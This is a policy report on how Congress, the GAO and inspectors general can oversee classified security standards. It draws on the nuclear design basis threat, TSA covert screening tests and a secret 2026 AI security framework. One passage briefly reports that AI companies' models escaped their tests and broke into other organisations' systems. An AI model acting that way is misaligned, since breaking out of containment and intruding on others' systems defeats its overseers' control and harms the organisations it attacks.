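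The pilot's confidentiality rules could also hinder oversight. The government would have to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for anything that companies told it under the programme. A company could share the intelligence it received only with other participating companies and the intelligence agencies, unless the NSA's director allowed more. Read literally, this rule would stop a company from showing the intelligence to a congressional committee without permission from the agency that the committee was overseeing.

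### A public hearing on a secret threat

A committee that does not specialise in intelligence can still hold a useful public hearing on a secret standard. In 2006 a House subcommittee on national security held one to ask whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had strengthened its security standards since September 2001. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, had commissioned the GAO report on the design basis threat. Shays was a Republican, like the president, so he was not simply attacking the other party.

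The GAO's investigators could see the protected details, and outside witnesses could base arguments on their published report. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the director of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told the subcommittee that the commissioners had voted to remove two more weapons from the assumed attack after their staff had already made concessions to the industry. She quoted the GAO's finding that removing weapons was significant because of "the strength of the NRC staff's intelligence analysis" for including them.

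Brian also compared the Commission's secret standard with that of the Energy Department, which guards nuclear weapons sites and had relied on the same intelligence. According to Brian, the Department required its sites to defeat a force three times as large as the one in the Commission's standard, and to be ready for the weapons that the Commission had rejected. The Commission replied that the comparison was invalid because thieves at a weapons site would have to fight their way in and out, while attackers at a power plant would be suicidal. Brian answered that the worst attack on a weapons site would also be suicidal, since the attackers could set off a nuclear device there.

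This public argument about whether the standard was adequate took place without anyone publishing the number of attackers, but secrecy still limited it. The GAO withheld the name of one rejected weapon, describing it only as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. Brian said POGO believed it was the rocket-propelled grenade. If she was wrong, the Commission could not easily correct her without giving away the answer. POGO is a campaigning organisation, and its figure of three times the force needs more caution than the passages it quoted from the GAO. The subcommittee could embarrass the Commission but had no power to restore the rejected weapons to the standard.

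### What a member can say afterwards

Suppose a senator on the intelligence committee reads a classified baseline for AI companies and sees that it does nothing about bribed employees. She can vote to withhold money, and she can tell reporters that she has read the baseline and that it worries her, but she can't tell them why. If a colleague from the other party has also read it and says it is excellent, voters have only party loyalty to help them decide whom to believe.

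The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, so the senator could in principle read the passage aloud on the Senate floor. But her colleagues could punish her, for example by taking away her committee seat, and the agencies might tell the committee less in the future. Most members would need a very strong reason to take those risks.

Both chambers also have a formal procedure for releasing classified information against the president's wishes. In the Senate, the intelligence committee first votes that disclosure would serve the public interest and notifies the president, who has five days to object. To block the release, he must object personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing. The committee can then refer the dispute to the full Senate, which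 considers it in closed session and makes a decision by vote that the president cannot veto. The House has a very similar rule.

A committee would rarely have good reason to release a whole security baseline through this procedure, because attackers would read it too. The procedure is better suited to a single finding, such as that the standard does not address insider threats. Even that would help attackers until the companies fixed the problem, so a responsible committee would probably wait, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission waits for a plant to correct a weakness. The procedure may be most useful as a threat, because an agency that knows a majority of the committee is willing to publish has a reason to negotiate over a declassified summary.

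### The case for closed oversight

Defenders of closed oversight reply that members can be effective without publishing anything. The senator in the example could tell the NSA's director in a closed hearing that the committee will not fund his programme until the standard deals with bribery. An official may accept a private correction that he would fight in public, where it would look like a defeat. He may also describe weaknesses more frankly when no reporters are present, and members have less reason to make speeches. On this view, the public gets a better standard without learning that anyone improved it.

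The argument is a good one about the quality of the standard. Committees do act on what they hear in private, and some of the results are public. The Senate's bill, for example, shows that the intelligence committee wants the NSA to share more threat information with AI companies. The argument is much weaker on public assurance, because the public could not tell a committee that forced ten corrections from one that skipped the briefing. Closed oversight also depends heavily on the agency, which supplies most of the facts and most of the experts who can interpret them.

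Committees could tell the public more without disclosing anything sensitive. The chair and the senior member of the opposing party could jointly state whether they had read the full standard, how often officials had briefed them, and whether the agency had fixed what they objected to. The two have political reasons to disagree, so the public would have some reason to trust a joint statement. Its value would still depend on whether they and their staff understood the technical questions.

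### Letters in 2026

Most of the public pressure over the AI framework in 2026 came from Democrats in the minority, who could ask for information but could not compel anyone to provide it. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials about the government's policy on limiting access to advanced AI models. One of them was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, who had some of the best access to information in Congress but was still asking in a public letter what the policy was. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the senators requested an unclassified response within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". They argued that sudden restrictions from a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, and that the rules should ultimately be set by statute.

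The request for an annex was sensible because it removed the excuse that a full answer would reveal secrets. The administration may have replied in private, but if so, the reply did not satisfy the senators' party. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had written again, this time about the industry's influence on the still-unreleased framework. Later that month, the agencies refused to give Protect Democracy any of it.

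Members of Congress began asking in August why the Commerce Department's testing centre had stopped publishing its reports. In November the White House did not respond to specific questions from the Associated Press about the centre. Instead, it sent a general statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force and his science advisers' forthcoming report on risks. ABC News published the AP story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

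Individual members of Congress also had trouble getting information about classified military contracts. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Defense Secretary and seven technology chief executives about agreements that put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms* quotes her complaint that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had given "no details of the breadth or substance of the contracts" beyond saying that they allowed all lawful operational use.

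Nineteen House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' models had escaped their tests and broken into other organisations' systems. They needed his help because a minority cannot schedule hearings. A larger group wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noting that the company had not released the relevant logs. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reported that Johnson's spokesman had not responded to requests for comment and that neither chief executive had publicly answered the letters.

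Secrecy explains only part of this record. Classification rules did not prevent a public hearing with two chief executives, but the minority needed the majority's cooperation to hold one.

### What the new majorities can compel

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027 they will chair every committee, including both intelligence committees. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas they would issue.

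A committee chair can disclose a lot even without a subpoena. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records from his own party's administration. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The release is a useful precedent for AI security because the records came from the same department, although no one has suggested that they were classified.

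The new committee chairs could subpoena the seven-page framework, the emails about trusted partners, and the testing centre's unpublished findings. The agencies could no longer cite the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions, but the president could claim executive privilege. If officials refused to comply, a committee could vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to prosecute any criminal case. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoenas could easily last longer than the two-year Congress that began it.

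AI companies would be easier to compel. Several commented on a draft of the framework or heard the final version, and they cannot claim executive privilege. If a company objected that the document is now classified and belongs to the government, a committee with cleared staff and a secured room could offer to receive it there. Compelling companies would probably not work for a baseline that the NSA had classified from the start and shown only to cleared employees.

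New laws will be harder. A statute that forced the administration to publish the framework, or to send every committee a future baseline, would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate). The Democrats are well short of both, and in the Senate they also lack the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. Their best chance is to attach a reporting clause to a bill that the president wants. Lau and colleagues describe how members of both parties were already trying this with chip export rules and the annual defence bill. A vote to release classified information, by contrast, would not need the president's signature or Republican support.

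The split between committees may continue after the election. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. A senator who had backed a joint House-Senate committee lost his bid to lead the Senate Democrats on 1 December. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is an informal group, so it can't issue subpoenas, and joining it gives members no additional right to read a classified standard.

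## What can the Government Accountability Office find in a classified review?

A congressional committee that doubts a secret standard can have auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) read it. The GAO belongs to the legislative branch, although the president nominates its head, the Comptroller General, who serves for 15 years. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* sets out its main powers. The next section of the Code requires the office to review a programme if either chamber orders it to or a committee with jurisdiction asks, and also lets it start a review on its own initiative. A single senator or an informal caucus cannot require a review.

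### What the office has a right to see

Agencies must give the Government Accountability Office the information it needs about their work, and its auditors may inspect their records. If an agency delays, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to describe the withheld record and give a reason. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the president and Congress and, after another 20 days, sue. Auditors who leak a record face the same penalties as the agency's own staff.

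Classification alone does not bar such a lawsuit. But the Comptroller General cannot sue over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that a statute specifically keeps from the office. The president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, can also block a suit. To do so, either official must certify that the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal or law-enforcement documents could cover the record, and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's work. They cannot delegate that decision and must explain it in full.

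Spy agencies follow additional rules. The U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* requires the Director of National Intelligence to issue a directive on what the Government Accountability Office may see. Under the resulting directive, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), agencies must cooperate "to the fullest extent possible". They may not refuse access categorically. If they turn down a request, they must look for another way to meet it and justify any final refusal in writing. But they generally do not have to open their files to audits of "core" intelligence work (collection operations, analysis, counterintelligence operations and funding), and they must always withhold information about sources and methods and covert action.

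The directive is better suited to reviewing how an agency is run than to reviewing its spying. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) credits the directive with reviving the office's role in intelligence oversight and gives the spy agencies' use of contractors as an example. The Director of National Intelligence can amend the directive at any time in consultation with the Comptroller General. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, carries a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction", so agencies may now be following different rules.

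### How auditors studied the nuclear standard

The best-documented example is the 2006 review of the design basis threat for nuclear power plants. Christopher Shays, the subcommittee chairman who later held the public hearing, asked the GAO how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had revised the threat in April 2003, how the plants had responded, and whether the NRC's mock attacks had improved since the GAO's 2003 review.

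GAO's auditors began in November 2004. The Commission gave them its documents but blacked out passages containing other agencies' classified information. The auditors marked the passages they wanted, and the Commission asked the agencies for permission to share them. All but one agreed, which left the auditors without some of the text they had requested even though the Commission was cooperating. GAO did not name the agency that refused, so readers can't judge how much the missing text mattered.

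The GAO's reviewers saw the drafts of the threat description, three staff reports on the intelligence behind it, the industry's written objections, and the commissioners' votes with their reasons. They interviewed three of the four commissioners who had made the decision, and asked officials at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security how they viewed the danger.

The auditors also toured four plants, one in each of the Commission's regions, and interviewed randomly chosen guards in private, without managers present. At two other plants they watched inspections, including three rounds of mock attacks. GAO staff with a professional background in security joined the tours. In one bullet-resistant guard post, they noticed that curtains hung to keep out the sun were blocking the view and that camera equipment was blocking several of the gun ports. They suggested replacing the curtains with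 tinted glass. The auditors did not test the plants' defences themselves, and they warned that the four plants they toured could not be taken to represent all 65.

### How the assumed attack changed

GAO thought the Commission's method was generally logical. The Commission's threat staff started with weapons and tactics that terrorists had used, then considered how often they had used them, against what kind of target, and whether in a stable country or a war zone. The commissioners accepted the staff's number of attackers, which fell within the range of most known terrorist cells.

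In January 2003, while still analysing the intelligence, the staff sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to several parts of it.

| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | What the threat staff then did | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | So large a bomb was unlikely, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Cut it to the size the industry had proposed | Accepted the smaller bomb, though one commissioner wanted the larger |
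| Weapons | One would make existing shielding obsolete; another would cost up to $7 million a site to defend against at first | Dropped several | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | Up to $8 million a site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept it | Kept it, but let plants reduce the risk by screening and monitoring employees |

The Commission attributed these changes to further analysis, but GAO pointed out that the intelligence itself had not changed. Both could be true, since people can reread the same evidence and reach a different conclusion. However, the staff chose the smaller bomb partly because it would not be "reasonable or practical" to include the larger one, which is a judgement about the plants rather than about terrorists.

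The Commission told the auditors that it had run the analysis and the consultation simultaneously to save time after the September 2001 attacks. It had since gone back to analysing before consulting.

The commissioners' own cuts were harder to follow, because their summary of the decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons. In the voting record, one commissioner wrote that these were the weapons of an "enemy of the United States", which the regulations do not require plants to defend against. Another asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to face them. A third wanted to keep them, and told the auditors that plants could afford to defend against one of them. GAO accepted that commissioners may decide what is reasonable for private guards, but complained that they had never agreed on criteria. The Commission's officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce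 the commissioners' discretion.

The office could trace all this because it had every version of the standard. If the author of a security baseline for AI companies removed the bribery of employees from the assumed attack because the companies found the defences too expensive, the final text would not show the change, and someone would have to read the earlier draft to find it.

### The lapse before the mock attack

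The auditors also observed ways that guards might learn about a mock attack before it began. Participants walk through the site before each attack to check that nobody will get hurt. During one of these walks, a plant employee made motions that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would try to reach that evening. At another inspection, guards could watch the attackers take up their positions inside the protected area before the exercise started. Many people who had signed nondisclosure forms also knew the planned scenarios.

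GAO said these hints may have helped the guards perform better, but it did not claim that any guard had used them. The Commission said it had revised the procedure for the safety walks and told its inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge. An auditor who only read the inspection reports in Washington might never have learned of the problem.

Auditors called one plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". Mock attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether guards had "shot" them first. The laser equipment that simulates gunfire had problems, and some referees were plant employees with no security background. The Commission kept its inspectors at the plant until the owner had installed more equipment. The owner said it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the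 Commission judged the plant's defence adequate in a second inspection.

That is good evidence of enforcement at one plant, but it could not show enforcement at the plants that the Commission had yet to test. The Commission had tested 27 of the 65 sites by 30 March 2006, according to *Nuclear Power* (Wells, 2006), the testimony that GAO's director for the review gave at Shays's hearing.

### Agency comments and the public version

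The office sends the agency a draft before publishing. The Commission commented on the classified version in January 2006 and made the same comments on the public version in February. It rejected "any implication of arbitrariness" and asked the auditors to include its reasons for consulting the industry so early. The auditors did so but kept their criticism. The Commission neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations.

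The Commission's staff also found Safeguards Information in the public draft, and the auditors removed it. GAO called the public version substantially the same as the classified one, minus some details about the threat and the plants' security. Outsiders cannot compare the two, but the review evidently left in the embarrassing parts, since the public version describes the reduced vehicle bomb, the dropped weapons and the failed exercises.

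GAO's public review came out on 4 April 2006, three years after the commissioners had approved the design basis threat. At that pace, a public review of an AI security baseline could describe rules that the government had already replaced.

### Three recommendations marked as implemented

GAO publicly records what agencies do about its recommendations, so outsiders can follow up on a report even when they cannot read the standard. It marked all three recommendations from 2006 as "Closed - Implemented", but they were not implemented equally fully.

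The office had asked the Commission to have someone other than the threat staff collect industry feedback. Other branches now collect the comments and evaluate them first, although the wording still allows the threat staff to seek feedback after giving senior managers an initial assessment. The Commission also issued a guideline on the training and responsibilities of the people who referee mock attacks.

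GAO had also asked the commissioners to set out the factors that make a threat too much for private guards, and how to weigh them. It closed this recommendation by citing the Commission's public rule of 2007, which added cyberattacks to the threat and clarified that the "enemy of the United States" exception was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The rule helps to define an enemy, but GAO's entry doesn't mention any factors for deciding what is reasonable, or how to weigh them. A committee that only counted closed recommendations would have thought the commissioners had provided both.

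### Two standards for the same kind of material

Shays also had the office compare the secret security standards of the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each agency oversees sites that hold weapons-grade material, which terrorists could make into a nuclear bomb. The Department's sites belong to the government, while the Commission's belong to private companies that work mostly for the Department. The office finished a classified report in February 2007. Shays, by then the subcommittee's senior minority member, asked for an unclassified summary, and the office wrote one.

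That summary, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), explains why the two agencies assumed different attacks. The Department had relied on the Postulated Threat, an assessment led by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Commission had helped write that document but did not think it applied to commercial sites, and it planned, as usual, only for attacks that private guards could handle. Since September 2001, the two agencies had also not fully shared classified information about how someone might misuse the material.

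The office recommended a common design basis threat because the material was equally dangerous wherever it was stored. Both agencies refused. In a letter to Shays, the Commission's chairman, Dale Klein, wrote that the material comes in many forms, some more attractive to thieves than others, and that the office had oversimplified the differences between the sites (NRC 2007). He added that the Postulated Threat was a Defense Department product that did not represent the intelligence agencies as a whole. The agencies agreed to cooperate on mock attacks and computer modelling, which cost them much less than a new design basis threat would have.

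Outsiders had little basis for judging this dispute, because the summary did not give the forms or quantities of material at each site or state outright which standard was stricter. POGO, the campaigning group whose director had testified in 2006, supplied some of the missing details. In its *GAO Report*, POGO named two private sites, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, and its director said that they held exactly the same material as the Department's weapons sites but prepared for about half as many attackers. POGO's claims call for some caution, because it also took a criticism about industry influence that the auditors had made of power plants and applied it to these two sites.

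According to POGO, the classified version was 40 pages long, and the two agencies took six months to agree on releasing four. Those figures may not be exact, because GAO's website lists the public file as seven pages and the auditors dated their work on the summary from May to September. By either page count, the public got a small fraction of the report.

The public version of the 2006 review omitted much less than the 2007 version, probably because most of the 2006 findings were about how people had made a decision. The auditors could describe who had talked to whom without revealing the size of the bomb. The 2007 review found a gap between two secret standards, and an attacker would want to know how large the gap was and which sites were weaker.

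### Judging the assumed attacker

The office could assess how the Commission had chosen its threat much better than it could assess whether the choice was right. When the auditors asked intelligence and law-enforcement officials about the number of attackers, the officials had no information that contradicted the Commission's figure. But they stressed how uncertain the figure was and how little intelligence there was on threats to nuclear plants. The auditors did not propose a different number.

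Comparing two standards avoids part of this difficulty. The office did not need its own theory of terrorism to ask why similar material had different protection. It could make a similar comparison for AI, since the Pentagon has agreements to run companies' models on its classified networks. If the NSA required much less of a company's data centre than the Pentagon requires for a copy of the same model, auditors could ask why. There might be a good reason, as Klein argued there was for the nuclear sites. The comparison would also not reveal a problem if both standards were too weak in the same way.

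The office can also draw on outside experts. In a later report on research reactors, GAO told the Commission to reassess the consequences of a terrorist attack using assumptions that better reflected the full range of expert opinion. The Commission disagreed with several parts of the report. For AI, this approach would probably be limited by the disagreement among RAND's experts over what it takes to stop the most capable states. Auditors could tell Congress that the NSA had listened to only one side, but they would be no better able than anyone else to determine which side was right.

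Even a correct judgement by GAO would not change the standard by itself. Under ODNI's directive, a spy agency has 60 days to send the relevant committees a written response to a recommendation, and it can refuse. Congress would then have to use legislation or funding to push for the change.

### If the NSA wrote the standard

An AI security baseline written by the NSA would be harder to audit than the nuclear standard. The Commission received its intelligence from other agencies, but the NSA is itself an intelligence agency, so ODNI's directive would govern its refusals to give auditors information. Rules on how a company stores model weights seem to be ordinary administration, which auditors can usually examine. But the threat assessment behind those rules is intelligence analysis, and officials could call the whole effort to stop foreign spies counterintelligence. If the president designated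 it that way, the office could not sue the NSA for its records or subpoena the companies for theirs.

Auditors might therefore get the rules and the inspection results but not the intelligence or the early drafts. That would let them check whether companies were complying, but not whether an assumed attack had shrunk after the industry complained, which was the main finding of 2006.

Access to the companies would be uncertain even without such a designation. The office can subpoena a private company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see, and the statute does not cover access to buildings. A law creating the baseline could solve this by giving auditors a right to inspect companies' records and data centres and to see the drafts.

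The seven-page framework for reviewing AI models might be easier to get. Protect Democracy requested it from four agencies whose main work is not intelligence. The agencies say it is classified, but that claim would not by itself defeat a lawsuit by the Comptroller General. However, they also claim Exemption 5, one of the two exemptions that the president or the budget director can invoke to block a suit.

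### Disputes over the office in 2025 and 2026

Russell Vought, the budget director, has said that the GAO "shouldn't exist". According to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course over the leadership of the GAO* (2025), he also told agency heads to treat its reports and legal opinions as non-binding. Its recommendations were already non-binding, but agencies now had the White House's permission to ignore them. The same year, the administration tried to place a team from its cost-cutting unit, the Department of Government Efficiency, inside the GAO. The GAO refused, saying it belongs to the legislative branch.

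Gene Dodaro, the last permanent Comptroller General, retired in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since December 30. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, one of Vought's deputies, to succeed Dodaro. At Ueland's hearing, Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the budget office of refusing to cooperate with audits. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* describes such refusals as common across the administration. Most of the known disputes concern money that agencies failed to spend, and none involves a secret security standard.

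Ueland promised to be nonpartisan. His critics object to his present job and to how he was chosen. A commission of ten members of Congress is supposed to recommend at least three candidates to the president after a long search, but this time it did not. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that more than 20 former inspectors general signed a letter against him, and that at least one Republican senator, Thom Tillis, opposed confirming him in a batch with other nominees. The White House wanted a vote before Democrats took over the Senate in January. James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, said the White House had followed the letter of the law, but he was not sure it had followed the spirit.

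The office is also shrinking. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would pay for 3,210 full-time positions, about 450 fewer than it had at the end of fiscal 2024. Brown says in FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* that the losses may delay the start of reviews. MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget* reports that she still plans to examine intelligence capabilities and cybersecurity in 2027. If a committee asks for a review of AI security and the NSA withholds its records, whoever leads the office will have to decide whether to send the 20-day letter.

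## What do inspectors general add, and how independent are they?

An inspector general works inside the agency, whereas the GAO has to ask the agency for access. Each large federal agency has an inspector general, with a staff of auditors and investigators who look for waste, fraud and failures. The inspector general reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The head supervises the inspector general but normally cannot tell them what to investigate. At the largest agencies, the president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice.

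The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from private companies. In March 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General described this to Congress as a broad right of access with only two exceptions. Inspectors general can recommend corrections but can't order them. They can add a direct test of whether security works, at least where the agency's own staff provide it.

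### Which inspector general would cover the standard

Congress has given some agency heads the power to stop an inspector general's work. At Homeland Security, this power applies when an audit needs information on subjects such as intelligence, counterterrorism or undercover operations, according to PolicyRisk's *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of Homeland Security*, an unofficial summary of the statute. The Secretary can forbid the audit, a subpoena or access to the information, on the grounds that this is necessary to protect national security or prevent a harmful disclosure.

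By law, the Secretary must give the inspector general written reasons for doing this within seven days, according to the official text on govinfo, the federal government's online library of laws. The inspector general then has 30 days to send Congress a copy of those reasons and a response. The Treasury Secretary has a similar power, and the Energy Secretary can keep that department's inspector general from seeing secret nuclear data.

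| Who writes the standard | Inspector general | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The NSA's own, and the Defense Department's | The Defense Secretary, at least for the Defense Department's inspector general |
| Commerce Department | Commerce's | The Act appears to give the Commerce Secretary no such power |
| Homeland Security | Homeland Security's | The Homeland Security Secretary |

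The Defense Secretary's control extends to audits that need information on intelligence or counterintelligence, according to CustomsMobile's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, an unofficial copy of the law. A standard for stopping foreign spies from stealing model weights could easily involve both. If Commerce wrote the standard, its inspector general would therefore be harder to stop, but would probably have fewer staff with experience of espionage.

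If several agencies shared the standard, each inspector general would see only part of it. The framework for reviewing AI models, for example, came from officials at the Treasury, the NSA and a Homeland Security agency. The National Cyber Director's office, which refused to release the framework, is part of the White House and has no inspector general.

Inspectors general can combine their work, and Congress can order them to. It did so in 2008, and five of them then published a joint unclassified report on President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance programme. A law that created a shared AI standard could require a similar joint report.

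### Smuggling fake weapons through airports

Airport screening provides the best evidence of what an inspector general can learn about a secret standard. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, screens passengers at 450 airports and keeps many of its procedures secret. The department's inspector general sends in red teams, undercover testers who pose as passengers and try to carry simulated weapons and explosives through checkpoints. Between 2004 and 2015, the office completed eight covert-testing audits of passenger and baggage screening.

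In June 2015, ABC News reported leaked results from a new round of tests. Screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96 percent, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Reporters still disagree about how many airports the teams visited. The Washington Times (2015) said eight, but other outlets have said 15 or dozens. The inspector general, John Roth, couldn't settle the matter by publishing the report because its results were secret. The DHS Office of Inspector General instead released a one-page summary, *Covert Testing of the Transpiration [sic] Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015).

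A high failure rate does not necessarily mean that a real attacker would usually succeed. John Pistole, a former head of TSA, told a House hearing that the testers knew the agency's protocols exactly and could hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. His objection is fair if the standard assumes an attacker with no inside knowledge. It would be much weaker for an AI standard, because a foreign intelligence service might well have a source among the AI company's staff.

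The leak had quick effects. TSA's acting head lost his job, and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson ordered mass retraining of screeners and an overhaul of their procedures. In September Roth told senators he was gratified by the department's response and hoped that TSA's days of "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending.

Earlier findings had been less effective. Roth (2015) told a House committee that the office's 2014 tests of checked-bag screening had found no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million of spending. TSA also had no way to check independently whether its explosive detectors were working to the correct standard. The public summary of the 2014 tests was three paragraphs long. The leak may not explain the stronger response in 2015, because the department's leaders would have received the classified results anyway, and a 96 percent failure rate is hard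 to ignore.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether the reforms worked. The office tested checkpoints again in 2017, and its public summary reported weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. The office made eight recommendations but published no failure rate to compare with the leaked one. International Airport Review reported that a member of Congress who attended a classified briefing called it "disturbing" and reminded colleagues to keep the details secret. After a later round of baggage tests, the office withheld even its three recommendations, though TSA said it agreed with them.

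### A warning that TSA's leaders could not read

In July 2025 the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, let passengers keep their shoes on during screening, ending a requirement in place since 2006. The inspector general's red teams then found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a rare urgent warning that an agency head must pass to Congress within a week.

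Noem's department raised the classification of a key finding to Top Secret. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, a department memo of 18 September limited access to 13 people: three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff, seven department employees and one person in the president's executive office. Nobody from TSA's leadership was on the list, so the agency that ran the checkpoints could not read the finding it was supposed to act on. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction, but she did not.

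Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November 2025. Federal law and department policy gave officials 90 days to say whether they agreed and what they would do. They missed the deadline and did not answer letters Cuffari sent in December, February and March. Meanwhile, Noem told lawmakers under oath that the department had implemented all of the recommendations. Cuffari wrote in a memo of 4 March that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this.

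Almost nobody except Cuffari could have contradicted Noem, and he did so without revealing what the scanners had missed. But the public learned of his memo only because someone gave it to congressional staff and CBS News obtained it. The GAO could not help because, as Senator Chuck Grassley told Noem at a hearing, it had been unable to get the report for its own review (CBS News, *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*).

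The department said it was confident in its several layers of security and that TSA had run more than 1,000 red-team tests of its own in the past year. Those tests may have been rigorous, but TSA has a mixed record of acting on its own findings. The GAO reported in 2019 that officials sometimes took up to seven months to assign an office to start fixing a weakness.

President Trump fired Noem in March 2026. In a letter on 3 April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded an end to the shoe policy, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). Passengers were still keeping their shoes on in September, according to CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*.

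### Who decides what to black out

Roth's longest public dispute with TSA was over a 2014 audit of the department's computer systems at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York. His staff found overheated computer rooms, missing fire protection and weaknesses in TSA's servers. TSA marked parts of the report as Sensitive Security Information, a category for unclassified details that could help someone attack transport. The category works much like Safeguards Information at nuclear plants. An inspector general cannot lawfully publish anything TSA has marked this way, as *IG Protests TSA's Edits of Audit Report* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015) explains.

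Roth's staff had finished the draft in July, and TSA was supposed to review it within 30 days. Officials first told him on 20 October that they wanted passages blacked out, according to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015). He challenged the redactions in a memo to Pistole, who had the final decision and still ran the agency Roth had just criticised.

Roth pointed out that his office had published the same kind of information in earlier reports, and he said it "posed no threat to transportation security", The District Sentinel reported. TSA maintained that all of it was too sensitive to release. Roth published the report on 23 January 2015 with the passages blacked out, along with his protest.

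Roth and TSA had a very similar argument two years later. Roth's office sent TSA a summary of its computer audits at several airports, and TSA blacked out six pieces of information that had already appeared in public reports, according to MeriTalk. One was about warning lights on batteries in server rooms, which Roth had described in a public audit of Dallas/Fort Worth airport. He accused TSA of "abusing its stewardship" of the category, but again had to publish with the redactions.

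TSA could have argued that facts which are harmless separately become useful to an attacker when collected in one place, as they are in a summary report. This is sometimes true, but nobody outside TSA had the power to decide whether it was true of these batteries.

Roth had his own office decide on redactions that the law did not require, and he made officials identify a specific, actual harm from publication. That policy could not override TSA's legal power over Sensitive Security Information. An inspector general reviewing a classified AI standard would have the same problem, because the agency that classified the standard would decide what the public report could include.

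The office still publishes strong criticism of TSA. In October 2026 it reported weak access controls on the agency's computer systems that an attacker could exploit to compromise networks, according to *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026). A month later it reported that TSA had failed to enforce its own screening rules for workers at about 20 airports. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) describes how some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them. The public can understand this enforcement finding without knowing how the scanners work.

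These methods would not transfer completely to AI companies. TSA's screeners are mostly federal employees, so the inspector general tests the department's own operation. A data centre would belong to the AI company, so the inspector general would probably need a new law or the company's consent to send in an undercover tester. The inspector general could still check whether the NSA's staff had inspected the data centre, and could subpoena the company's records.

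### Reporting a classified problem

Employees often know about a failure before any auditor does. Suppose an AI company told the NSA that it had installed a device to slow down copying of its model weights, and an engineer there knows it never did. If the requirement to install the device is classified, she could face prosecution for telling a newspaper.

Congress has created a lawful route for some people in her position. Under a statute published on govinfo, an employee of the NSA or of an NSA contractor who wants to report an "urgent concern" to Congress can take it to the Defense Department's inspector general. Employees of any intelligence agency, or of its contractors, can take one to the inspector general of the intelligence community. This lets them get classified information to Congress through someone who is allowed to handle it.

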